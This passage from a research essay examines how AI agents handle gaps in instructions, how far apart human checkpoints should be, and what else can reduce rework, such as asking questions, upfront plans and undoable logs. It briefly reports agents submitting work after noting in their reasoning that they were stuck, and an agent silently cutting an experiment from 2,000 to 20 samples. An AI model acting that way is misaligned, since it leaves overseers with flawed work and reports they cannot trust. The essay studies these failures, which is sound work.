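In many LHAW tasks, an agent could in principle notice the gap by reading the instructions carefully. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* around gaps that agents would discover only after starting work. They modified 300 coding and database tasks so that each contained three to five *blockers*, meaning pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one task, the agent must count the "quick" pit stops in a motor-racing database without being told what counts as quick.

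The agent can't find or guess the answers, and it needs all of them to complete the task. It can ask a simulated colleague, which answers questions about blockers and replies that any other question is irrelevant.

To check that the blockers were hard to see in advance, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the instructions for the database tasks without access to the databases. Its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. A round of questions before work started would therefore have missed most of them. Trinh and colleagues chose blockers that were hard to see in advance, so the result doesn't show that most gaps in real instructions surface late. In the freelance jobs that Li and colleagues studied, clients disclosed most of their added requirements early.

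Success rates fell sharply when agents had to find the blockers themselves. These are the results for three of the four models, again with three attempts per task:

| Model | Type of task | Success with all answers supplied | Success when the agent has to ask | Share of blockers it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
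| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67% | 1% | 27% |

An agent can notice most blockers and still fail most tasks. If it has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, independently of the others, it asks about all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of asking about all four at least once, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39% on database tasks. With eight blockers, that chance falls to 6%. If longer tasks contain more blockers, agents will fail them more often even if they are just as good at noticing each blocker.

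Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents do worse on coding tasks because their knowledge of ordinary programming leads them to fill gaps with common solutions that are wrong for the task. Unfamiliar business terms in a database are easier to recognise as gaps.

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that the models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did notice that something was missing. In 45% of what the paper calls Opus's alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which agents that had to put something in a box picked the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

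Many of the questions agents asked were not useful. On coding tasks, only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions were about a blocker. This may exaggerate the burden on a human colleague, because the simulated colleague treats all other questions as irrelevant, while a real one might have welcomed some of them.

Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward at the end for the share of blockers found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more unseen tasks. Training on database tasks also improved performance on coding tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to ask.

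### Newer models

Later results show at most modest progress. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 completes 27.7% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 completes 24.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested 15 models on a longer job, where the agent had to learn a client's requirements and then build a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The agents recovered 60% of 7,050 withheld facts and omitted or misrecorded the other 40%. Only 25% of the runs in the paper's main results passed, though some failed for reasons other than missing or wrong facts, such as poor use of the available computing time.

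Even the share of facts an agent recovers can be misleading. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes and forgets to mention that one driver must be back by 10:00. An agent might learn a lot about the vans and parcels and still produce a plan that can't work, because it never asked about the drivers' hours.

OpenAI makes the strongest claim for a recent model. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. Astra can keep working on other parts of the task until the user replies, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions. An agent that did this reliably would avoid much of the damage in these experiments, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often Astra asks when it should.

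### The limits of planted gaps

In LHAW, the timing experiment and HiL-Bench, the researchers created the gaps deliberately, so they can measure how much harm a gap does and how often an agent notices it, but not how many gaps arise in ordinary work. HiL-Bench also excludes gaps that agents can get around, because Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that agents passed more than 5% of the time without asking. But a principal who forgets a detail at random will often forget one that the agent can guess.

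The planted gaps also can't show whether longer tasks contain more gaps, because the researchers chose how many to put in each task. To estimate the damage in a forty-hour job, we would have to combine the damage from each gap with a count of gaps in real work, and the available records don't include that count.

Every planted gap also has an answer that somebody already knows, much like when a director forgets to say which quarter to chart. Planted gaps are a poor model of the £40,000 bequest, because the director had no view on it until the chart appeared.

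## Whether the growth justifies short tasks with checkpoints

Splitting the charity's forty-hour donation system into forty one-hour tasks leaves all the same decisions to be made, and changes only who makes some of them and how soon the director sees the others.

### What splitting changes

Suppose one of the forty tasks is to import the old records, and another is to build a screen where staff can merge duplicates. To write these tasks, the director has to decide whether the agent merges duplicates before the import or staff merge them afterwards. In a single long run, the agent would have made that choice. Now the director makes it before anyone has looked at the records, perhaps without noticing that it is a choice.

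Other decisions still arise within the short tasks. When the agent reaches the Okafors in the ninth task, it faces the same question as in the ninth hour of a long run. But with short tasks, the director sees the result at the end of that hour and can correct a wrong merge before thirty-one more tasks build on it. She can also use the results of earlier tasks when writing later ones. After seeing a £40,000 bequest flatten a chart, she will probably mention bequests the next time she asks for totals.

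One long run with planned stops would bring the same two benefits. At each stop, the principal would review the work, add instructions and let the agent continue, without anyone having to divide the project into pieces that make sense separately. The principal's main choice is therefore how often to stop.

### How far apart the checkpoints should be

Checkpoints take time, but so does redoing work that depends on a wrong decision. A simple formula balances the two, using these quantities:

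- *c* is the cost of one checkpoint, in hours.
- *r* is the number of decisions per hour that the principal would reverse on seeing them.
- *w* is the share of the work after such a decision that the agent has to redo.
- *s* is the spacing, meaning the hours of work between checkpoints.

Checkpoints every *s* hours add a loss of *c*/*s* per hour of work. A wrong decision can fall anywhere between two checkpoints, so the agent works for another *s*/2 hours on average before the director looks, and has to redo *ws*/2 hours. Since wrong decisions arise *r* times an hour, the total loss per hour of work is *c*/*s* + *rws*/2.

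The first term falls as the spacing grows, and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*s*² + *rw*/2, to zero gives the spacing with the lowest loss, *s* = √(2*c*/(*rw*)). At that spacing the two terms are equal.

The steady-rate example had 0.06 consequential unanticipated decisions an hour. If the agent gets half of them wrong, *r* is 0.03. Suppose a checkpoint takes a quarter of an hour and the agent has to redo all the work it did after a wrong decision, so *w* is 1. The best spacing is then √(0.5/0.03), or about 4.1 hours.

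| Spacing | Checkpoints, per hour of work | Redone work, per hour of work | Total loss per hour | Loss over 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.27 | 10.6 hours |
| 4.1 hours | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 4.9 hours |
| 16 hours | 0.016 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 10.2 hours |

With these numbers, stopping every hour is about as wasteful as stopping every 16 hours. The director doesn't need to find the best spacing exactly, though, because halving or doubling it raises the loss by only a quarter.

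The formula is an approximation that works only while *rs*, the expected number of wrong decisions between checkpoints, is well below one. At a spacing of 4.1 hours, *rs* is 0.12. With a single review after forty hours, it is 1.2, and the formula gives 24 hours of redone work. That figure counts some hours twice, because some of the work depends on more than one wrong decision. If the agent went back to the first wrong decision and redid everything after it once, the expected rework would be about 17 hours. But redoing that work would introduce new wrong decisions and require another review.

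Computer engineers have used the same rule since 1974 to decide how often a long calculation should save its state, so that a crash doesn't destroy all the work. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a simpler derivation of J. W. Young's original result. The best interval between saves is √(2 × average time between failures × time to save). The average time between failures is 1/*r*, so the two rules are identical when *w* is 1. A machine that fails once an hour and takes one second to save should save every 1.4 minutes.

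Delegated work doesn't always fit the assumption that a failure spoils everything done since the last checkpoint. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) calls it an open question whether the formula is accurate for programs that redo only the work the failure affected. In the donation system, a wrong rule for merging donors affects the mailing list but not the card payments. If the agent has to redo only a quarter of the later work, the formula gives a checkpoint every 8.2 hours.

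The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the agent can't tell which part of a stretch is sound and has to redo the whole stretch, the loss becomes *c*/*s* + *rs*, and the best spacing is √(*c*/*r*), or 2.9 hours.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a rule of this kind for AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. They estimated the costs from one set of data and correctly predicted the best interval for another at every checking cost they tried. This is good evidence that the trade-off applies to language models. But they used a program that could determine whether each segment was correct, and a director looking at merged donor records often can't do that.

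### Why the total length drops out

The formula doesn't include the length of the whole task. At the same rate of wrong decisions, the director should check the work about every four hours, whether the job is the eight-hour database job, the forty-hour donation system or a project of four hundred hours. Longer jobs contain more unanticipated decisions and need more checkpoints in total, but not more frequent ones.

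Growth in the number of unanticipated decisions doesn't by itself justify short tasks with checkpoints. The spacing of checkpoints depends on how many such decisions arise per hour, and that rate stays the same if the number grows in proportion to task length. For example, a forty-hour job with five times as many unanticipated decisions as an eight-hour job has the same number per hour, so knowing about the increase doesn't help someone decide how often to check.

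The formula supports looking at the donation system before the fortieth hour, because a wrong decision in the second hour would be followed by thirty-eight hours of work. Delay would do just as much harm if that were the only wrong decision in the project.

More reliable agents can work longer between checkpoints, but the best spacing varies inversely with the square root of the rate of wrong decisions. Cutting that rate to a quarter, from 0.03 to 0.0075 an hour, only doubles the best spacing, from 4.1 to 8.2 hours. For the donation system, one review at the end is better than two reviews only if the agent makes fewer than one wrong decision in 1,600 hours, about a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

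### What does favour closer checkpoints

The formula assumes that each further hour of delay adds the same amount of work to redo. If the damage compounds, the best spacing is shorter. For example, if a wrong decision left uncorrected for *t* hours takes *t* + 0.2*t*² hours to fix, one left for five hours takes ten hours to fix. The best spacing then falls to about 3 hours, and the loss from stopping only every 16 hours triples, from 0.26 to 0.77 per hour.

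In Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often, which suggests that errors compound. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, late information often lost its value, which also supports placing checkpoints closer together. Neither result implies that the best spacing depends on the length of the whole task.

If the rate of wrong decisions rises during a task, checkpoints should get closer together. For example, if the rate in the last ten hours of work on the donation system is four times the rate in the first ten, the last checkpoints should be half as far apart as the first ones. The rate could rise if many parts of the system interact.

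If the rate falls instead, the checkpoints should get farther apart as the task goes on. In the freelance jobs described earlier, clients added requirements about 6.7 times as fast in the first quarter of the conversation as in the rest. If wrong decisions followed the same pattern, the later checkpoints should be about 2.6 times as far apart as those in the first quarter.

The rate also differs from run to run. *Cadence* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 inspected a coding agent's work at fixed intervals and gave it guidance. Without monitoring, the agent had solved 145 of the 300 tasks and had not solved the other 155. The best interval differed between the two groups, but a principal can't know beforehand which group a task belongs to.

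Irreversible actions need a different kind of checkpoint. If the agent emails four thousand lapsed donors in the third hour, a review in the fourth is too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about releasing software, noting that a checkpoint after an irreversible step can only document the result. The director should therefore require approval just before the emails go out, whether the task takes two minutes or forty hours.

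### Whether the reviewer notices

So far, we have assumed that the director notices every wrong decision at the next checkpoint. Suppose instead that at each checkpoint she misses half of the wrong decisions still standing. A wrong decision then stands for one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, which triples the redone work at any given spacing. The best spacing falls to 2.4 hours, and even then the loss is 0.21 per hour instead of 0.12.

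A checkpoint may not give her a new chance to catch a mistake, however. If the agent shows her only a summary with the number of merged records, she can read it ten times without learning that the agent merged Samuel Reed's record with his son's. More checkpoints of that kind would take up her time without catching any errors.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested checkpoints with people. They first watched eight participants supervise real agents. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually searched the agent's history from the beginning for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time this process takes.

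In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Adding checkpoints during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred this to a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This fits the idea that most of the lost time comes from work done after the error.

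These results probably don't carry over fully to a forty-hour project. The tasks took about four minutes, and the participants were already watching the agent, so a checkpoint didn't interrupt anything else. The errors were also clear-cut, such as taking a tomato instead of an onion.

In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was unclear whether that counted as wrong. The hotel choice is much closer to an unanticipated decision than the tomato is. A principal who has never considered whether a better location is worth the extra money can be expected to do so at a checkpoint only if the agent or the display draws attention to it.

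Frequent requests for approval can also make a reviewer less careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also cite research showing that people tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. This matters for late-formed preferences, because a director who has never thought about bequests on charts may accept whatever the first chart does with them.

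Suppose the director misses 70% of wrong decisions when checkpoints are hourly, but 20% when they are every four hours. The loss would be about 0.34 per hour with hourly checkpoints and 0.15 with four-hourly ones. The loss is higher with hourly checkpoints because they take four times as much of her time but only reduce the average time a wrong decision stands from 3 hours to about 2.8.

Mitchell and colleagues connect these problems to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice and awareness its human operator has when something goes wrong. This would affect both a director who lets the agent run for weeks and one who approves every step without reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend improving oversight rather than giving it up, through interfaces that help reviewers follow the work, training to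 recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

Their paper argues a position and draws on many kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how often reviewers of AI agents miss decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that applying Bainbridge's idea to software agents is "analogical rather than measured". It recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases as well, so the director could estimate how many problems she misses.

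*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, gives more direct evidence. Developers missed important details when they scanned an agent's work quickly, especially on longer and more complex tasks. Some relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, to notice that the agent had gone off course. The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. Long tasks may therefore make each review less effective, which would be a reason to place checkpoints closer together even if the rate of wrong decisions stayed constant.

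### What an interruption costs

At each checkpoint, the director needs time to stop other work and remember the state of the project, and then more time to read what the agent has done. The reading takes longer if more work has piled up.

Suppose she needs ten minutes to get back into the project and a minute and a half to read each hour's worth of work. The reading takes the same total time however the checkpoints are spaced, so of the two, only the ten minutes affects the best spacing, which is 3.3 hours. If she were in the middle of writing a grant application and needed forty minutes to switch over and back, the best spacing would be 6.7 hours.

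Reading time may also grow faster than the amount of work. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people spent 38% less time on each confirmation when they had checkpoints during the task, because they only had to consider the most recent steps. Participants also had increasing trouble finding problems in long activity logs.

Checkpoints can also leave the agent waiting. If the director is away until Monday, a checkpoint on Friday afternoon stops the work for the weekend. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if all execution stops, one ambiguous case can hold up unrelated, low-risk work. The agent can keep building the payment page while it waits for an answer about the Okafors.

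### Giving instructions in pieces

A checkpoint also helps only if the agent makes good use of what the principal says there. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that language models do much worse when they get their instructions in pieces. They split 600 complete instructions into parts, and a simulated user revealed at most one part per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, the simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then revealed in later messages how many snowballs he could make in an hour, how many melted and how many he needed.

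Average performance across 15 models fell by 39% when the instructions were split into parts and sent in separate messages. When the models received the same parts together in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the fall. The models often gave a complete answer too early, guessed at missing details, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. In a smaller test with two models, the problem appeared even when the instructions came in only two parts.

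On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions and 59% with instructions in pieces. Repeating all the instructions in a final message raised the score from 59% to only 77%.

Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that models from GPT-5 onward lost an average of 33% accuracy, compared with 39% for earlier models. Some lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

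Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using a scale from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. They also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had them produce the final answer again. This raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, so part of the problem comes from models reading their own earlier replies. Replacing the replies helped a lot when models had to choose software commands, but it made their code worse. Laban's team recommends starting a new conversation from a summary when things go wrong, but these results suggest that this won't suit every kind of work.

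Training may remove most of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models lost at least 31% of their performance when instructions came in pieces, and that a method in which models teach themselves recovered 75% to 100% of the loss.

These experiments give the director good reason to share what she already knows at the start. If she has a complete specification for the donation system, handing it over in forty instalments could make the result worse. But the experiments compare giving information late with giving it early, and when a decision is unanticipated, the director can usually only give the information late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues compared those two options and found that late information usually helped or made little difference. Most of the tasks in the experiments on piecemeal instructions were also short exchanges, so they don't show how much an agent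 loses when it gets one correction partway through hours of work.

### Bounded tasks and supervised steps

Some researchers favour bounded tasks for reasons unrelated to the number of unanticipated decisions. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) noted that studies of very advanced AI usually imagined it as the mind of a rational agent pursuing goals. He proposed looking instead at how people develop AI systems and at what the systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines an AI service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, in contrast to an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

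A bounded task can still be long. The donation system is bounded if the director sets a budget, a deadline and a list of requirements. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem had a bounded result and ran for 11 days. Drexler's approach therefore gives a reason to limit an agent's purpose and resources, but not to stop it every hour.

The research organisation Ought (2022) gives a stronger argument for looking at intermediate work. It distinguishes process-based systems, where people supervise steps they can understand, from outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results. One of its examples is an AI that advises a business on product launches and hiring. An outcome-based version would learn from business returns which decisions looked good in hindsight, while a process-based version would imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have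 AI tools to help evaluate them.

Ought prefers to supervise the process partly because people often can't observe the outcome in time. In such cases, reviewing the steps can reveal a wrong decision that reviewing the result would miss. Suppose the charity asks an agent which donors to approach about leaving money in their wills. The director won't know for decades whether the advice was good, and she can learn very little from the finished list of names. But she can ask how the agent chose them, and may find that it favoured people who had recently been ill.

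This argument applies to short tasks as well as long ones, since an agent could produce the list in ten minutes. It also holds only if the principal can understand the steps. Asking the charity's director to approve the 30,300 theorems behind the Fermat proof would have helped little, while a program could check them all. When a reliable acceptance test exists, the principal may do better to spend her limited time stating the result more exactly.

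Ought places Drexler's services between the two kinds of supervision because each service has a clearly defined role in a larger system, but developers train it on its results. A charity could likewise use one agent for donor records and another for payments, and look closely only at what passes between them.

### The case for longer runs

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around AI agents, recommends letting routine work proceed without review while it stays within limits that the people in charge have stated in advance. Too much oversight reduces the benefit of delegating, and reviewers do worse when requests are too frequent or rushed. The proposal still recommends human input when that could resolve an ambiguity before the agent does a lot of work in the wrong direction.

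Another argument for long runs is that an agent can often redo four hours of human work in minutes. The formula gives an hour's worth of the agent's work the same value as an hour of the director's time. If the agent's work is instead valued at a tenth as much, the best spacing between checkpoints rises from 4.1 to 12.9 hours. The director could let the agent finish the whole eight-hour database job, look at the result and have it redo anything she dislikes. This is probably better than stopping halfway when the agent can redo the work easily and nobody uses it before she has seen it.

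The argument is weaker where redoing the work also takes other people's time. If staff have already entered a week of new donations into the wrongly merged database, someone has to separate those donations by hand. The declared envelope doesn't prevent this either, because the director told the agent to merge duplicate records, and she could have excluded Samuel Reed and his son only if she had thought of them beforehand.

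## Other ways to handle unanticipated decisions

Checkpoints are better than leaving an agent alone until it finishes, at least when wrong decisions are common and take a lot of work to correct. But a director who doesn't want to stop every four hours has other options. She can let the agent ask when its instructions don't cover a decision, make more decisions herself before the work starts, explain what the new system is for, or let the agent decide everything as long as she can undo its choices later. If any of these handles the same decisions in less of her time, the case for checkpoints is weaker.

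### Asking when a gap appears

If the agent asks only when it needs an answer, the time the director spends depends on the actual number of gaps, so she doesn't need to estimate the rate beforehand. The steady-rate example had 2.4 consequential unanticipated decisions in forty hours. If the agent noticed every one and each answer took the director 15 minutes, she would spend 0.6 hours on them and nobody would redo any work. Evenly spaced checkpoints took about 4.9 hours.

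Most of that saving disappears if the agent misses some gaps. Suppose it notices half of them and guesses right on half of the others. The director still needs a checkpoint about every 5.8 hours to catch the wrong guesses, and the total loss, including the time she spends answering questions, is 3.8 hours. If only one in four of the agent's questions is about a real gap, which is roughly what HiL-Bench found for Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tasks, the loss rises to 4.7 hours and asking saves almost nothing. Questions she can answer in seconds, such as which quarter to chart, would add much less to the loss.

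Asking the director can settle things she forgot to write down and questions that come up only during the work, such as what to do about the married couple with one email address. For the £40,000 bequest, a question alone would do little, and the agent would have to show her the chart with and without it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which presents a framework based on the roles users can take, calls this arrangement "user as a consultant". The agent plans and carries out the work but consults the user about preferences and expert knowledge. The paper does not specify when the agent should consult, but warns that the stage at which it does can affect the quality of the feedback.

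*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a person works alongside web-browsing agents. The team had no reliable signal for when to interrupt the person, so they told the system to ask for help only after its other agents had failed. This works when a product is out of stock, because the purchase fails. It works badly when an agent has to decide whether to merge the records of J. Okafor and Joan Okafor, because merging them doesn't produce an error.

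Some models can tell when instructions are incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on complete and shortened descriptions of software problems. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 distinguished them well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. None of the six usually asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it. Because how often agents ask questions varies so much between models, tasks and prompts, the director can't assume her instructions were complete just because an agent asked nothing.

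### Settling more before the work starts

The director could instead answer questions and review a plan on the first day. In Magentic-UI, this takes place in three steps:

1. The system checks whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
3. The user edits the plan, directly or by sending messages, and has to accept it before any work begins.

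Mozannar and colleagues argue that a misunderstanding is much easier to fix at this stage than after a run of several hours. A plan can also prompt users to share knowledge they hadn't thought to mention. In their example, a user clearly asks for a Surface laptop charger but doesn't say where to look for it. The agent plans to look on Amazon, and the user changes the plan because they know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger.

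This method works well for forgotten answers. The director will probably notice if the plan for the chart includes "add up gifts from July to September". But a plan lists steps and usually omits the choices within them, so "merge duplicate records" looks sensible to someone who hasn't thought of Samuel Reed and his son.

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents jobs lasting from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. The interviewees said that written plans left agents to choose which directions to pursue, which hypotheses to prioritise and how to resolve ambiguities. One interviewee discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000, a detail nobody would expect to find in a one-page plan.

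The best time for questions may therefore be shortly after the agent has looked at the material. In HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 asked about far more of the gaps once it could explore the databases. The director could give the agent read-only access to the donor files for an hour and then answer all its questions together. This should work better when most questions come up early than when the difficult ones appear in week three.

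A single round can also include only a limited number of questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to train a model to choose which questions to ask. For the donation system, a question about who may see bank details should come before one about the colour of the buttons.

A rough draft might reveal what the director thinks of a bequest on a chart, which a written plan won't do. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* that AI systems produce rough drafts to help people discover what they want, then do a quick test run of the whole job to expose hidden constraints. For the charity, a test run could take fifty records through every stage, from the old database to a thank-you email addressed to the director herself. Petridis and colleagues based the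 proposal on interviews about how people write instructions and did not test it. A test run of fifty records would also miss most of the rare cases.

### Explaining the purpose

A statement of purpose may help the agent handle cases the instructions don't anticipate. Suppose the director writes, "We want donors to feel thanked and never chased, and we would sooner lose a payment than annoy someone." Even if she has never considered what should happen when a card expires and the system retries the payment three times, the agent can infer that the donor shouldn't get four emails about it.

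Legal scholars have studied a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act or a court decides afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

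A rule is worth writing when the same question will come up many times. If the director needs an hour to write a rule about raffle tickets, and she and the agent would otherwise spend two minutes on each case, the rule saves time after thirty cases. Ten thousand donor records may well contain thirty raffle tickets, but they may contain only one married couple who share an email address and donate separately. A general statement of purpose is a quicker way to handle that couple.

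Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be crude, and a court can weigh a dozen considerations when it applies a standard. So adding detail to the director's statement of purpose doesn't necessarily turn it into a set of rules. If she decides what "chased" means only when she sees the emails, the agent has to predict her decision, which is especially hard when she hasn't formed a preference yet.

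An agent also can't get missing facts from a task's purpose. It may know that the charity wants donors to feel thanked, but it can't tell from that whether J. Okafor and Joan Okafor are the same person.

Armies rely on this method when orders no longer fit the situation. A commander states what an operation should achieve, so that subordinates can change the plan and still serve its aim. The US Army added this "commander's intent" to its doctrine in 1982. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that clear communication from commanders matters more when units are likely to be spread out or hard to contact. An agent on a long unattended run is in a similar position, because it can't rely on getting an answer.

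But people often read the same intent differently. In an experiment with four US Army battalions, 16 company commanders each received two reports of new developments and said how they would respond. Their battalion commanders had already said how they expected the company commanders to respond. The statements of intent contained enough information to help with both reports. Although the officers shared a profession and a chain of command, the responses matched the battalion commander's intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and three of those matches were coincidental. Some of the other responses may have been good ones that the battalion commander hadn't considered.

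Practice seems to help. In a field test with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, two hours of working through scenarios increased the teams' agreement about their commander's intent. A director could similarly describe five invented donors to the agent and ask what it would do about each. She would catch some misreadings before they affected real donors.

People who use AI agents don't seem to trust them to work from a purpose alone. Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for the same long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The participants gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI exhaustive, step-by-step instructions because they expected it to take requests literally and miss their intent. One participant copied the whole human version, then told the AI to report daily and get in touch whenever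 it was uncertain. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the study shows what people believe about AI, but not which version works better.

There is some evidence that agents use general background on long runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, 2026) gave research agents pairs of prompts that differed in one fact about the user, then left them to work alone. For example, one charity's director might mention that most donors are over seventy, and another's that most are students. A pair scored 1 if each report's main advice fitted its own user, 0 if the advice didn't differ in the expected way, and −1 if it fitted the other user. Across models from five companies, the final reports averaged 0.83. The agents' searches, scored on a similar scale, averaged only 0.15, so the agents looked for much the same information but drew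 different advice from it.

This suggests that agents can apply something they learned at the start to recommendations they write much later. It doesn't show that the users would have agreed with those recommendations. A language model did the scoring, with limited human checks, and its readings were consistent for only 63% of the pairs of reports.

### Making decisions easy to undo

The director could also accept that the agent will make some wrong decisions, and set up the task so that they are easy to reverse. The agent would work on a copy of the database, keep both original records whenever it merged two donors, and log each choice with the alternatives and its reasons. She would read the log at the end and undo any choices she disliked.

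This can greatly increase the time between reviews, though it doesn't reduce the number of unanticipated decisions. If the agent had to redo only 1% of the work that followed a wrong decision, instead of all of it, the best spacing between reviews would rise from 4.1 to about 41 hours, so the donation system would get a single review, at the end. A wrong merge might well be that easy to undo, but a wrong choice about how to store payments might not be, because much of the later code would depend on it.

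Reviewing finished work also suits cases where people don't know what they want until they see it. The director sees the bequest on the actual chart, decides she hates it, and has the agent remove it.

Some actions can't be undone, so the agent needs approval before it takes them. Magentic-UI's developers sorted actions in advance. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges each click. The model could make mistakes too, so a director who cares about four thousand lapsed donors would do better to block the agent from sending emails altogether.

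The log can omit a decision because the agent doesn't recognise that it is making one. An agent that merges records with one general rule may log the rule without mentioning Samuel Reed. The director can also overlook a decision that was logged.

Suh and colleagues studied this second problem with 14 researchers. Each reviewed two completed research runs, which lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. An average run contained 22 options the agent had put off and 6 it had ruled out. For one run, the researcher had a written record next to the agent's output. For the other, Atlas also displayed the decisions as a tree, with branches for options pursued, put off or ruled out.

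The written record contained the same options, but participants often couldn't find them. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 3.8 with the record alone and 6.0 with Atlas, and all 14 preferred Atlas for this. Eight used the rejected and postponed options as a list of things to try next. The layout of a log can therefore matter as much as its completeness. But these are participants' own ratings, and Suh and colleagues did not measure whether people found more wrong decisions or could reverse them with little effort.

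When the agent set out the options and its reasons, one of the researchers in the earlier interviews followed its top recommendation about 80% of the time. The agent may usually have been right, or its well-written reasons may have made bad options look good. A director reading a log of decisions and their neat justifications faces the same uncertainty.

### Experiments with and without interaction

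Three experiments gave the same tasks to agents that worked alone and agents that could consult someone. The second group did better in all three, but each experiment also varied something besides the ability to consult.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. Agents received the full description, the vague one, or the vague one with a simulated user who could answer questions. Asking questions raised success on the vague versions by up to 74%. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

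The prompt in this comparison required the agent to ask questions, so the comparison shows how much answers help an agent that has to ask. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full description might not say. Sonnet 4 asked for this information in only 12% of cases, so it probably explains little of that model's improvement. Asking also helped most models in the newer tests by Pu and colleagues, where it was optional.

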